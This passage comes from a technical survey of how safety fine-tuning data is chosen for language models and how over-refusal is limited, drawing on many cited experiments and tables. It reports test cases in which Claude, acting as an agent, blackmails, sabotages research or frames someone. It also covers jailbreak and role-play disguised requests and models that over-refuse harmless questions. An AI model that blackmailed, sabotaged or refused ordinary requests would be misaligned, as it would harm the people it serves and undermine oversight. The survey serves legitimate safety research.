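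A good label doesn't prove that a feature reflects how the model works. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic tests of how well descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This may not matter much for choosing data, since a feature that reliably activates on questions about robbery is useful whether or not the model uses it.

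Rare features are a bigger problem because autoencoders can miss them. Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could find them. Three types each found 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each input as the Qwen-Scope autoencoders do, found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. Real models may behave differently, but the harms missing from safety data are often rare. If the autoencoder has no feature for such a harm, a dataset can reach 100% coverage without any examples of it.

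## Measuring coverage by what the model does

Behavioural coverage describes how a particular model responds to each kind of prompt, whereas embeddings and features describe the prompts in a dataset. A developer divides possible requests into cells, tests the model in as many cells as possible, and counts those in which it responds correctly. The cells where it fails are the gaps to fill. Several experiments since 2025 suggest that choosing safety examples by response type or by the model's failures works better than choosing at random, mainly when the budget is small. Some of the gain comes with more over-refusal.

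### The behavioural grid

Each cell of the grid combines three things:

- a kind of request, such as burglary or forged documents;
- a phrasing, such as a plain question or a scene in a story;
- a required response, such as refusing or answering.

Two shares then summarise the results:

share tested = cells with at least one test prompt / all cells

share correct = tested cells in which the model responds correctly / tested cells

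A developer should report both, because a model can get every tested cell right when hardly any cells have tests.

The kind of request and its phrasing need separate axes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes hazards, such as violent crime, from attacks, such as role-play. It tests each request with and without an attack, so any difference in failure rate comes from the phrasing. If the plain and disguised cells contained different requests, a higher failure rate in the disguised cells might only mean that those requests were harder.

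The required response depends on the developer's policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives a flat refusal the lowest of four helpfulness scores, even when the request is malicious. In OpenAI's tests on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, training models to give safe partial help raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than one point, compared with training them to refuse. It also made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose. A grid for such a model needs a third required response, help without the dangerous detail, and a judge that can recognise it.

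### An example with eight cells

Suppose a grid has two kinds of request, two phrasings and two required responses, which makes eight cells. A developer writes one prompt for each of seven cells and tests the model. They then add one training example, in which the model declines to write a scene where a chemist explains how to make a poison, and test again.

| Request | Phrasing | Required response | Test prompt | Before | After |
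|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Plain | Refuse | How do I get into a stranger's locked house? | Right | Right |
| Break-ins | Plain | Answer | How do I get into my own house without a key? | Wrong | Wrong |
| Break-ins | Story | Refuse | Write a scene where a burglar teaches lock-picking step by step | Wrong | Right |
| Break-ins | Story | Answer | Write a scene where a family comes home to a burgled house | Right | Right |
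| Invoices | Plain | Refuse | How do I forge an invoice? | Right | Right |
| Invoices | Plain | Answer | How do I spot a forged invoice? | Right | Right |
| Invoices | Story | Refuse | Write a scene where an accountant teaches a trainee to forge an invoice | Wrong | Right |
| Invoices | Story | Answer | (no test) | Unknown | Unknown |

The share tested is 7/8. The share correct is 4/7 before the new example and 6/7 after it.

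The questions about how to forge an invoice and how to spot a forged one use nearly the same words and share a subject, so their embeddings are probably close. The model correctly refuses the first and answers the second. A coverage measure based on text similarity could count both as covered by a single training example that refuses a request about forged invoices, even though that example would train the model to respond wrongly to the second question.

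The burglar and accountant scenes share little besides their story form, so an embedding that mainly reflects subject would place them far from each other and from the chemist. Training on one refusal fixes both because the model was vulnerable to the story form, not to either subject. In the TRIDENT experiments, training on one type of disguise likewise gave little protection against a different one.

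The model still refuses to help people who have lost their own keys, and fixing that requires a harmless example. The chemist refusal could also have made the model refuse harmless scenes. The grid would show this for the burgled family but not for invoices, because the harmless invoice scene has no test.

### Counting the cells

Grids grow quickly. A grid with 14 kinds of harm, ten phrasings and two required responses has 280 cells, so testing each cell with ten prompts would take 2,800 tests. Even ten prompts give little information about a single cell, since a model that fails on 10% of such prompts still gets all ten right about 35% of the time.

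Covering every pair of properties takes fewer tests than covering every full combination. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) uses this approach to audit benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Nine yes-or-no properties have 512 full combinations but only 144 pairwise ones. Together, the existing benchmarks broadly covered the individual properties but left many combinations of the rarer ones untested.

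In the eight-cell example, four prompts are enough to include every pair: the stranger's house, the burgled family, spotting a forged invoice, and the accountant's scene. Before the extra training, testing these four would have revealed the failure on the accountant's scene but not the failures on the burglar's scene and the lost key.

The result also depends on how much each cell counts. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) audits benchmarks against a grid of attack techniques. Weighting each cell by its number of techniques gives coverage of about 80%, largely because 74% of all techniques belong to one category, those for getting past a model's safety training. The paper argues for counting cells equally, since a category may have few techniques only because few people have studied it.

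Because every cell counts equally, the share tested depends on how the cells are divided, and shares are comparable only when the grid is the same. If the developer in the example split the cell for plain harmful requests about break-ins into one for houses and one for cars, the share tested would fall from 7/8 to 7/9 without a test for cars, or rise to 8/9 with one.

### What text and behaviour each leave out

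Text coverage is measured without a trained model, so it doesn't account for what the model already does well. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and had Llama 3 8B answer each one 64 times. More than half of the requests (2,607) never produced a harmful answer. A text measure would treat a gap around one of these requests the same as a gap around a request that usually gets a harmful answer.

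Examples of what the model already refuses do seem to be less useful for safety fine-tuning. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided harmful prompts into those a model refused and those it answered. They gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the prompts differed, and mixed one group or the other into the fine-tuning data. The prompts that the model had answered led to a lower unsafe rate than the refused prompts on all three models tested.

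Behavioural coverage measures what the model does, but only in the cells tested, and it takes much more computation. Gupta and colleagues needed 320,000 answers per model, each judged by three classifiers. The results also apply only to the model tested. On DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 65.5% for Mistral 7B, 12.75% for Llama 3 8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. Further training on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, often raised these rates, especially when each training step changed the weights more, so a grid filled in before such training may be out of date afterwards.

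Feature coverage falls between the two, since it uses a model's internal activity but not its answers.

Distance between texts can also be a poor guide to how a training example changes a model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reviews work in which examples with no harmful content weakened a model's refusals. These examples shared a gradient with harmful ones, meaning that training on either pushes the model's weights in the same direction. An audit of subjects or wording would not have found this similarity.

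*In2Core* (2024) made an early attempt to measure coverage through gradients. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example would change if a training example had more weight:

influence = −(test gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (training gradient)

Here H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. A negative value means the training example helps. To measure how well the training data as a whole covered a test example, the researchers replaced the training example's gradient with the average gradient over all the training data. They compared the result with the model's perplexity on the test example.

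Across 250 test conversations, influence had a correlation of 0.56 with perplexity. Average text similarity to the training data had a correlation of only −0.087, so test conversations that resembled the training data were hardly easier for the model. But this was a weak version of text coverage, because it averaged similarity to all training examples, whereas coverage measures use the nearest one. Influence also had an advantage, because influence and perplexity both depend on the model's loss on the test example.

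The same paper reports that training on the half of the data with the best influence values gave lower perplexity on 250 test conversations than training on all of it. Those conversations had also guided the selection, so this isn't a fair test. On a separate general knowledge exam, the model trained on half the data scored 0.30 and the model trained on all of it scored 0.32. The experiment used only ordinary chat data and included no refusals.

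### Choosing examples by harm category and response

In an October 2025 paper, Pham and colleagues tested two of the grid's three axes, the kind of request and the response. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday examples from Alpaca plus 50 to 1,000 examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset.

They first compared the four types of request and response by adding 50 random examples of one type at a time, with ten random draws for each. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same with every type. They then compared four ways of choosing examples:

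- random selection from the whole safety set;
- category selection, which draws equally from each harm category, using labels from a language model;
- centre selection, which takes the examples closest to the average embedding of each category;
- similarity selection, which takes the examples most similar on average to BeaverTails examples from one category.

They also ran the last three on refusals of harmful requests alone. The table gives the average harm score, from 0 (no harm) to 4, on 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Without any safety examples, the score was 2.37.

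| Selection | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Category | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Centre | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Similarity | 2.04 | 1.91 | 1.29 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Category, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
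| Centre, refusals only | 2.09 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Similarity, refusals only | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

At 150 examples, random selection scored 1.48, category selection 1.32, and category selection from refusals 1.19. The error margins are 0.11 for random selection and 0.14 for category selection from refusals, so the difference between those two is probably real. At 1,000 examples, the same two methods scored 0.57 and 0.53, a difference within the margins.

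Balancing the categories made almost no difference by itself at 50 and 100 examples. At three of the four smallest budgets, restricting the pool to refusals lowered the score more than balancing the categories did, so the type of response seems to have mattered at least as much as the spread of topics. The study did not include random selection from the refusals alone, which would show whether balancing the categories adds anything once every example is a refusal.

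The results on SALAD-Bench were similar. With 150 examples, the attack success rate on its disguised requests was 27.4% for random selection, 23.4% for category selection, and 20.4% for category selection from refusals. With 1,000 examples, it was 7.1% for random selection and 6.3% for category selection from refusals.

Interpolation gives an estimate of the examples saved. Random selection scored 1.48 with 150 examples and 0.95 with 250, an average fall of 0.0053 per example. To match the 1.19 that category selection from refusals reached with 150 examples, random selection needs about

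150 + (1.48 − 1.19) / 0.0053 ≈ 205 examples

The attack success rates give almost the same number, 204. Choosing the examples saved about 55 of 205, or 27%. The error margin on the 1.19 alone gives a range of about 180 to 230 random examples. The true number is probably a little below 205, because harm falls fastest at first, so a straight line between the two measurements overestimates harm in the middle. The same calculation gives 135 random examples for 100 chosen ones and 325 for 250, so the saving is about a quarter in each case.

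The paper's abstract makes a much stronger claim, that only 0.05% more training data reduces harm by up to 41%. The 41% matches the fall from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples chosen from the refusals by similarity. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, and 0.05% would be ten, fewer than the smallest number tested. The 0.05% appears to be a slip, although the conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025), repeats it. The 41% is also relative to using no safety data, and 100 random examples reduced harm by 22%.

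Centre selection did well with 100 or 150 examples but worse than random selection with 350 or more. With 350 examples, centre selection from refusals gave an attack success rate of 15.2%, compared with 10.5% for random selection. This fits the idea that typical examples help most when there are very few examples, and that unusual ones matter more as the number grows. However, the centre and similarity results come from single runs, and some of their fluctuations are probably noise. With similarity selection from refusals, for instance, the harm score rose from 1.39 with 100 examples to 1.44 with 150.

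Category selection from refusals outperformed random selection on other models as well as Llama 2. Pham and colleagues tested four more models with 50 and 100 examples, and category selection had the lower harm score in all eight cases, by between 0.02 and 0.23. They also found that larger safety sets made the Llama 2 model refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o mini rewrote about 3,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers as refusals for roughly 70 cents. Training on random samples of these refusals gave lower attack success rates than training on BeaverTails pairs that were already safe. The refusals may also have been better written than the original answers, so the experiment doesn't prove that refusing made the difference.

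### Choosing examples by the model's own failures

Pham and colleagues looked at the responses in the dataset, not those of the model they were about to train, so their method would choose the same examples for a model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues' method, DataRx, compares the dataset's response with the model's own.

It starts from 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 harmful answers. The method records the model's internal activity at the end of each one and averages each group, giving a refusal centre and a compliance centre in every layer. The refusal score of any request and response is then

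refusal score = similarity to the refusal centre − similarity to the compliance centre

averaged over all layers, using cosine similarity. For each safety example, the method computes

gap = refusal score of the dataset's response − refusal score of the model's own response

and it selects the examples with the largest gaps. When asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, one model scored −0.10 with its own answer and 0.14 with the dataset's refusal, a gap of 0.24. It had already refused a request about robbing the Louvre, where the gap was −0.02.

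Zhang and colleagues compared this method with random selection and with category and centre selection from refusals. They fine-tuned three models on each of seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example per hundred task examples, about 70 to 100 in total. The table gives the average unsafe rate (%) over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety data and model | None | Random | Category | Centre | DataRx |
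|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 13.7 |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 12.3 |
| BeaverTails, Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Aegis, Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 32.9 | 32.7 | 30.0 |

DataRx had the lowest unsafe rate of these methods in every row. Its large improvement over random selection on BeaverTails is partly misleading, because random examples made the models less safe than using no safety data. The pool included bad responses, such as one that goes along with a plan to slip an insect into someone's food. Category selection is a fairer comparison because it uses only refusals. DataRx's unsafe rate was roughly half that of category selection for Llama and Qwen on BeaverTails, but on Aegis,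 another public safety dataset, it was only one to three percentage points lower. The table has no error margins, and elsewhere the paper gives 17.2% instead of 13.7% for Llama on BeaverTails.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues isolated the contribution of the model's own behaviour by comparing ranking by the gap with ranking by the refusal score of the dataset's response alone. Ranking by the gap gave a lower average unsafe rate in all six combinations of model and dataset, for example 0.7% instead of 3.4% for Llama on Aegis and 40.2% instead of 45.4% for Mistral on BeaverTails.

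Because DataRx scores each example separately, it could choose all its examples from one cell of the grid. Adding more Aegis data sometimes raised the unsafe rate, and the paper suggests that the chosen examples may have covered too few kinds of risk. Safer models also generally refused more of XSTest's harmless questions.

Gupta and colleagues measured this trade-off more directly. They kept the WildJailbreak requests that produced a harmful answer in at least one of 64 attempts, but not in all of them. They trained on either the half that produced harmful answers most often or a random half, using the model's own safe answers as the responses. They ran each comparison with the harmful requests alone and again with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks added. The table gives results on WildJailbreak's test prompts, with over-refusal measured on harmless prompts of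 the same kind.

| Model and training data | Attack success (%), hardest half | Attack success (%), random half | Over-refusal (%), hardest half | Over-refusal (%), random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, harmful only | 2.1 | 3.1 | 83.8 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, with harmless | 5.1 | 7.9 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful only | 1.1 | 0.9 | 90.0 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with harmless | 3.4 | 6.8 | 66.2 | 52.4 |

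When the data included harmless prompts, choosing the hardest requests prevented about three more harmful answers per hundred disguised harmful requests, but it also caused 14 to 19 more refusals per hundred disguised harmless ones. A grid with only harmful cells would have shown a clear improvement because it would not have measured those refusals.

The method also leaves out the worst failures, because it needs a safe answer from the model to train on. It dropped the five requests that the 8B model answered harmfully all 64 times. The 3B model had eight such requests. A developer would have to write refusals for these by hand or take them from another model.

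### The refusal signal in reasoning models

Reasoning models generate a chain of thought before they answer. When one gives a harmful answer, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a selection method based on the second kind of failure.

They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity at one token how likely it is to refuse:

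refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activity in the last layer, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. In several models with poor safety, the score rose during the reasoning to about the level of safer models and stayed there. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The method computes the drop for each prompt and selects the prompts where it is largest:

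drop = level during the reasoning − level just before the answer

The researchers also switched off a small share of the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens), choosing those that lowered the score most. This brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, which suggests that the drop in the score helps cause the failures.

To test the selection method, they fine-tuned two small reasoning models, versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The safety data came from a 40,000-example training set drawn from WildJailbreak. The table gives the unsafe rate (%) on plain requests from JailbreakBench and the attack success rate (%) on disguised requests from WildJailbreak.

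| Training data | Examples | Plain, Llama | Plain, Qwen | Disguised, Llama | Disguised, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Chosen by Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement and reduced general ability less than training on all 40,000. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, the Qwen model scored 45.4% before safety training, 44.7% after training on the 700 examples and 42.9% after training on the full set. The paper gives the selected share as 1.7% in some places and 1.3% in others, but 700 of 40,000 is 1.75%.

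The table has no row for 700 random examples, so it doesn't show that the drop is a good way to choose examples. In the experiments of Pham and colleagues, 500 random examples were enough to cut the attack success rate from an estimated 58% to 8.7%, and random examples might have worked here too. Yin and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal either.

The probe may also be detecting something other than refusal. Its training examples of refusal all came from harmful prompts and its examples of answering all came from harmless ones, so a probe that recognised only harmful subjects would have passed the same checks. The high score during the reasoning may therefore mean that the model has detected the harm but has no tendency to refuse.

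### Training on cases like the test

Once a developer finds the cells where a model fails, the obvious remedy is to train it on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic on a different kind of safety failure. Their tests made Claude an agent in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They attribute the failures largely to a gap in the safety training, which was then almost entirely chat conversations without tools. A grid made only of chat prompts would not have covered these failures.

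The researchers generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training it on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data reduced it to about 1%. The prompts were of the same kind, so no measure of prompts alone would have predicted how much the content of the responses mattered.

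In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so Claude doesn't have to act. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. Response quality mattered here too. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

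The two approaches differed most on tests that neither dataset resembled. In separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, the model trained on advice did best, and training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic had also used test-like dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who fills gaps with near-copies of the failed tests can therefore raise the share of correct cells without making the model safer elsewhere. Such a developer needs a separate set of tests that is never used to choose training data.

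## Adding harmless examples to limit over-refusal

A model trained only on refusals of harmful requests also learns to refuse harmless requests that share their words or topics. Covering more harms can make this worse, because each new topic adds words that can trigger a refusal. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these examples work best when they closely resemble the harmful requests in the data, though they often also make the model answer a few more harmful requests.

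### Why safety data causes over-refusal

Safety-Tuned LLaMAs provided early evidence that over-refusal can grow with the number of safety examples in the training data. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of the questions, even though its training data also included 20,000 everyday instructions with helpful answers. Tests of general ability did not reveal the problem, since this model did about as well on them as the one without safety data. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data had too few examples like the XSTest questions.

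Later work supports that explanation. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary harmless prompts alone, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks rose from 22% to 32%. Training on the hardest disguised harmful requests raised that rate to 84% and also raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to 32%. Adding an equal number of harmless lookalikes to the training data reduced the rate on plain prompts to 14%, still about three times the original rate.

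Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread of refusals through gradients. When a model trains on a refusal of request x, the log-probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) × ∇z(x)ᵀ

Here z is the model's list of raw scores for the first token of its response, and ∇z shows how these scores change with each weight. K is large when the same weights affect the response to both requests in similar ways.

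They measured K on 25 harmful and 25 pseudo-harmful requests from XSTest and 25 ordinary instructions. K was high between the harmful and pseudo-harmful requests and hardly changed during safety training, so learning to refuse one kind made the model more likely to refuse the other. The probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

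Single words can be enough to cause a refusal. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour. It answered when they changed those words to "bold" and "burst", although this is a hand-picked example.

### Turning harmful requests into harmless examples

Most of a harmful request is often harmless. A request for help in creating a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the whole request may learn to refuse these parts too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call what remains after removing the harm a refusal trigger. They turn triggers into training examples in four steps:

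1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful training request.
2. It rewrites the request, keeping those events and changing only what it must to remove the harm.
3. The researchers send the new request back to GPT-4o. If it refuses, they repeat the extraction.
4. They pair the new request with a helpful answer and add it to the training data.

For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents becomes one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

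To test whether models learn to refuse triggers, Xue and colleagues trained an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused requests, on refusals alone. Its refusal rate on the triggers rose from 4% to 100%. When harmless data made up 80% of the training weight, the model still refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of trigger versions that omitted more of the original details.

Among the general user questions in Koala, those that a safety-trained Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers, measured by the model's internal activity, than those it answered. This is a stronger result than the high refusal rates on near-copies of the training requests, which are unsurprising.

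They then compared 248 trigger examples with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca as the harmless part of the training data. The table gives refusal rates (%) on harmless tests and unsafe rates (%) on harmful ones. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase, and counted any other response to a harmful request as unsafe.

| Test | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: Alpaca | Llama 3: triggers | Qwen2.5: before | Qwen2.5: Alpaca | Qwen2.5: triggers |
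|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (harmless) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 3.3 | 43.3 | 15.0 |
| JailbreakBench (harmless) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| School mathematics (harmless) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| OR-Bench, hard (harmless) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 10.4 | 99.6 | 51.6 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 90.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful) | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
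| HEx-PHI (harmful) | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The triggers led to much less over-refusal on every test with about a ninetieth as many harmless examples, but the unsafe rate was one to seven percentage points higher. Xue and colleagues write that over-refusal fell below its level before safety training, but their results don't show this on any of these tests. On the hard part of OR-Bench, for example, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 17% before safety training to 59% after it.

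The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over Alpaca. The Alpaca model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which is worse than ordinary over-refusal, and the models Bianchi and colleagues trained on a similar mixture still answered everyday instructions. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the Alpaca version refused no mathematics problems and only 7% of the Koala questions. The triggers still helped with reinforcement learning, reducing refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67% to 18%, but the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 8% to 25%.

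Another experiment varied how closely the harmless examples matched the harmful ones. Dropping a single detail from the triggers raised Llama's refusal rate on Koala from 21% to 55%, almost as high as with Alpaca. It also cut the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.0% to 3.5%. This is the study's best evidence that closeness matters more than the number of harmless examples. Words such as "legally", which GPT-4o adds to make requests harmless, could also lead the model to answer harmful requests that contain them, a risk the study did not test.

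### Training on pairs of requests

*Safety for Whom?* uses a similar idea to teach the narrower rule of refusing political manipulation but answering other questions about politics. Training Qwen3-8B on refusals alone also made it safer on general harmful requests, but raised its over-refusal rate on XSTest from 2% to 74%.

The researchers then used a language model to turn each harmful training request into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. Adding these pairs to the training data reduced refusals of harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2% and refusals of harmful requests from 91.9% to 87.7%, measured on 1,539 pairs built from a separate source of prompts. That is about 443 fewer unnecessary refusals and 64 fewer correct ones. Whether this roughly seven-to-one tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm would come from answering the harmful requests.

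In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the same source of prompts but replaced harmless answers from an outside dataset with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Training on a model's own answers probably changes its weights less, which leaves its ordinary behaviour more intact.

### Separating the requests before safety training

Lu and colleagues try to stop refusals from spreading to harmless requests, rather than correcting over-refusal with more answers. Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training that uses 250 pseudo-harmful requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, and needs no written answers.

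In this stage, training pushes apart the model's internal activations for the two kinds of request at a middle layer, and pushes hardest on the pairs that are most difficult to separate. The later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals.

The theory behind the method is an upper bound:

size of K(x′, x) ≤ c × h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + a small remainder

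Here h is the activity at the chosen layer, c is a constant, and Q determines how much each part of the activity counts. Pushing the activities apart lowers the right-hand side, but K itself may not fall, because it may already be far below that bound. Lu and colleagues measured a large fall in K between harmful and pseudo-harmful requests, but the pseudo-harmful ones came from XSTest, which the model had just trained on.

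The table compares the method with safety training alone and with safety training that includes answers to the XSTest questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Safety only | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | With XSTest answers | 25 | 31 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Contrastive refinement | 2 | 17 | 19 |
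| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety only | 34 | 66 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With XSTest answers | 26 | 47 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Contrastive refinement | 7 | 29 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety only | 21 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | With XSTest answers | 16 | 41 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Contrastive refinement | 7 | 15 | 9 |

The XSTest results are weak evidence, because both remedies used those questions as training data. On OR-Bench, a fairer test, over-refusal was 11 to 37 percentage points lower than with safety training alone. The unsafe rate rose by one or two points on the larger models and fell on the smallest.

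The method causes a larger loss in general ability. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%. GPT-4o mini rated the new model's answers to everyday instructions above the safety-only model's 46% of the time.

### Training sets of pseudo-harmful requests

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also gives developers a ready-made set of pseudo-harmful requests, with about 15,000 training examples in 44 categories. One language model writes requests that seem harmful, and a second judges whether they are. A request stays in the set only if at least one of several other models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. The answers in the training examples distinguish the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one, help with the safe one, and advise caution about the unsafe one.

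FalseReject added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general instructions from Tülu 3. After training on this mix, Llama 3 8B refused 1.2% of FalseReject's own test prompts, down from 42.6%. Its refusal rate on the hard part of OR-Bench fell much less, from 55.4% to 35.3%. Safety did not measurably decline, and the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell slightly, from 5.3% to 4.4%.

The examples had an even larger effect on safety when the general data consisted of long chains of reasoning. Llama 3 8B trained on such data alone gave unsafe answers to 83% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Adding FalseReject examples with reasoning reduced this to 0%, even though all the requests in those examples were meant to be harmless. The reasoning explains what would be unsafe and why, which probably taught the model to recognise harm.

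*EVOREFUSE* describes an evolutionary search for harmless requests that a model confidently refuses. GPT-4o adds alarming words, a suspicious context or strong emotion to a request, then combines the most successful versions. A GPT-4o judge discards any requests it classifies as unsafe. The resulting training set has 3,000 requests, each with a helpful answer and a refusal, so it can be used for both supervised and preference training.

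Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the harmful requests in TRIDENT-Core, with or without pseudo-harmful examples from different sources. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse and the percentage of harmless requests that it refused. SGTest contains harmless requests that reflect life in Singapore.

| Training data | HarmBench, not refused | JailbreakV, not refused | XSTest, refused | SGTest, refused | EVOREFUSE test, refused |
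|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 66 |
| TRIDENT-Core only | 0 | 19 | 55 | 54 | 98 |
| With OR-Bench | 2 | 30 | 10 | 17 | 44 |
| With PHTest | 2 | 27 | 10 | 14 | 41 |
| With EVOREFUSE | 4 | 26 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| With EVOREFUSE, preference training | 5 | 33 | 5 | 6 | 23 |

Adding harmless examples from any of the three sources removed most of the over-refusal that TRIDENT-Core had caused on XSTest. The differences between the sources are small except on the EVOREFUSE test, which comes from the same search as one of the training sets. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded rose from 19% with TRIDENT-Core alone to 26%, or to 33% with preference training. Wu and colleagues describe the model's safety as uncompromised, which is true compared with the original model but not with the model trained on TRIDENT-Core alone.

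### Choosing requests near the refusal boundary

If over-refusal occurs where a model confuses harmful and harmless requests, harmless examples from that region should be the most useful. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, select them by internal activity. They average the activity for harmless requests that several models refuse and for harmful requests, and take the direction from the harmful average to the other. A candidate scores highly if it lies in this direction from the harmful average:

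score = cosine similarity between (candidate − harmful average) and (refused harmless average − harmful average)

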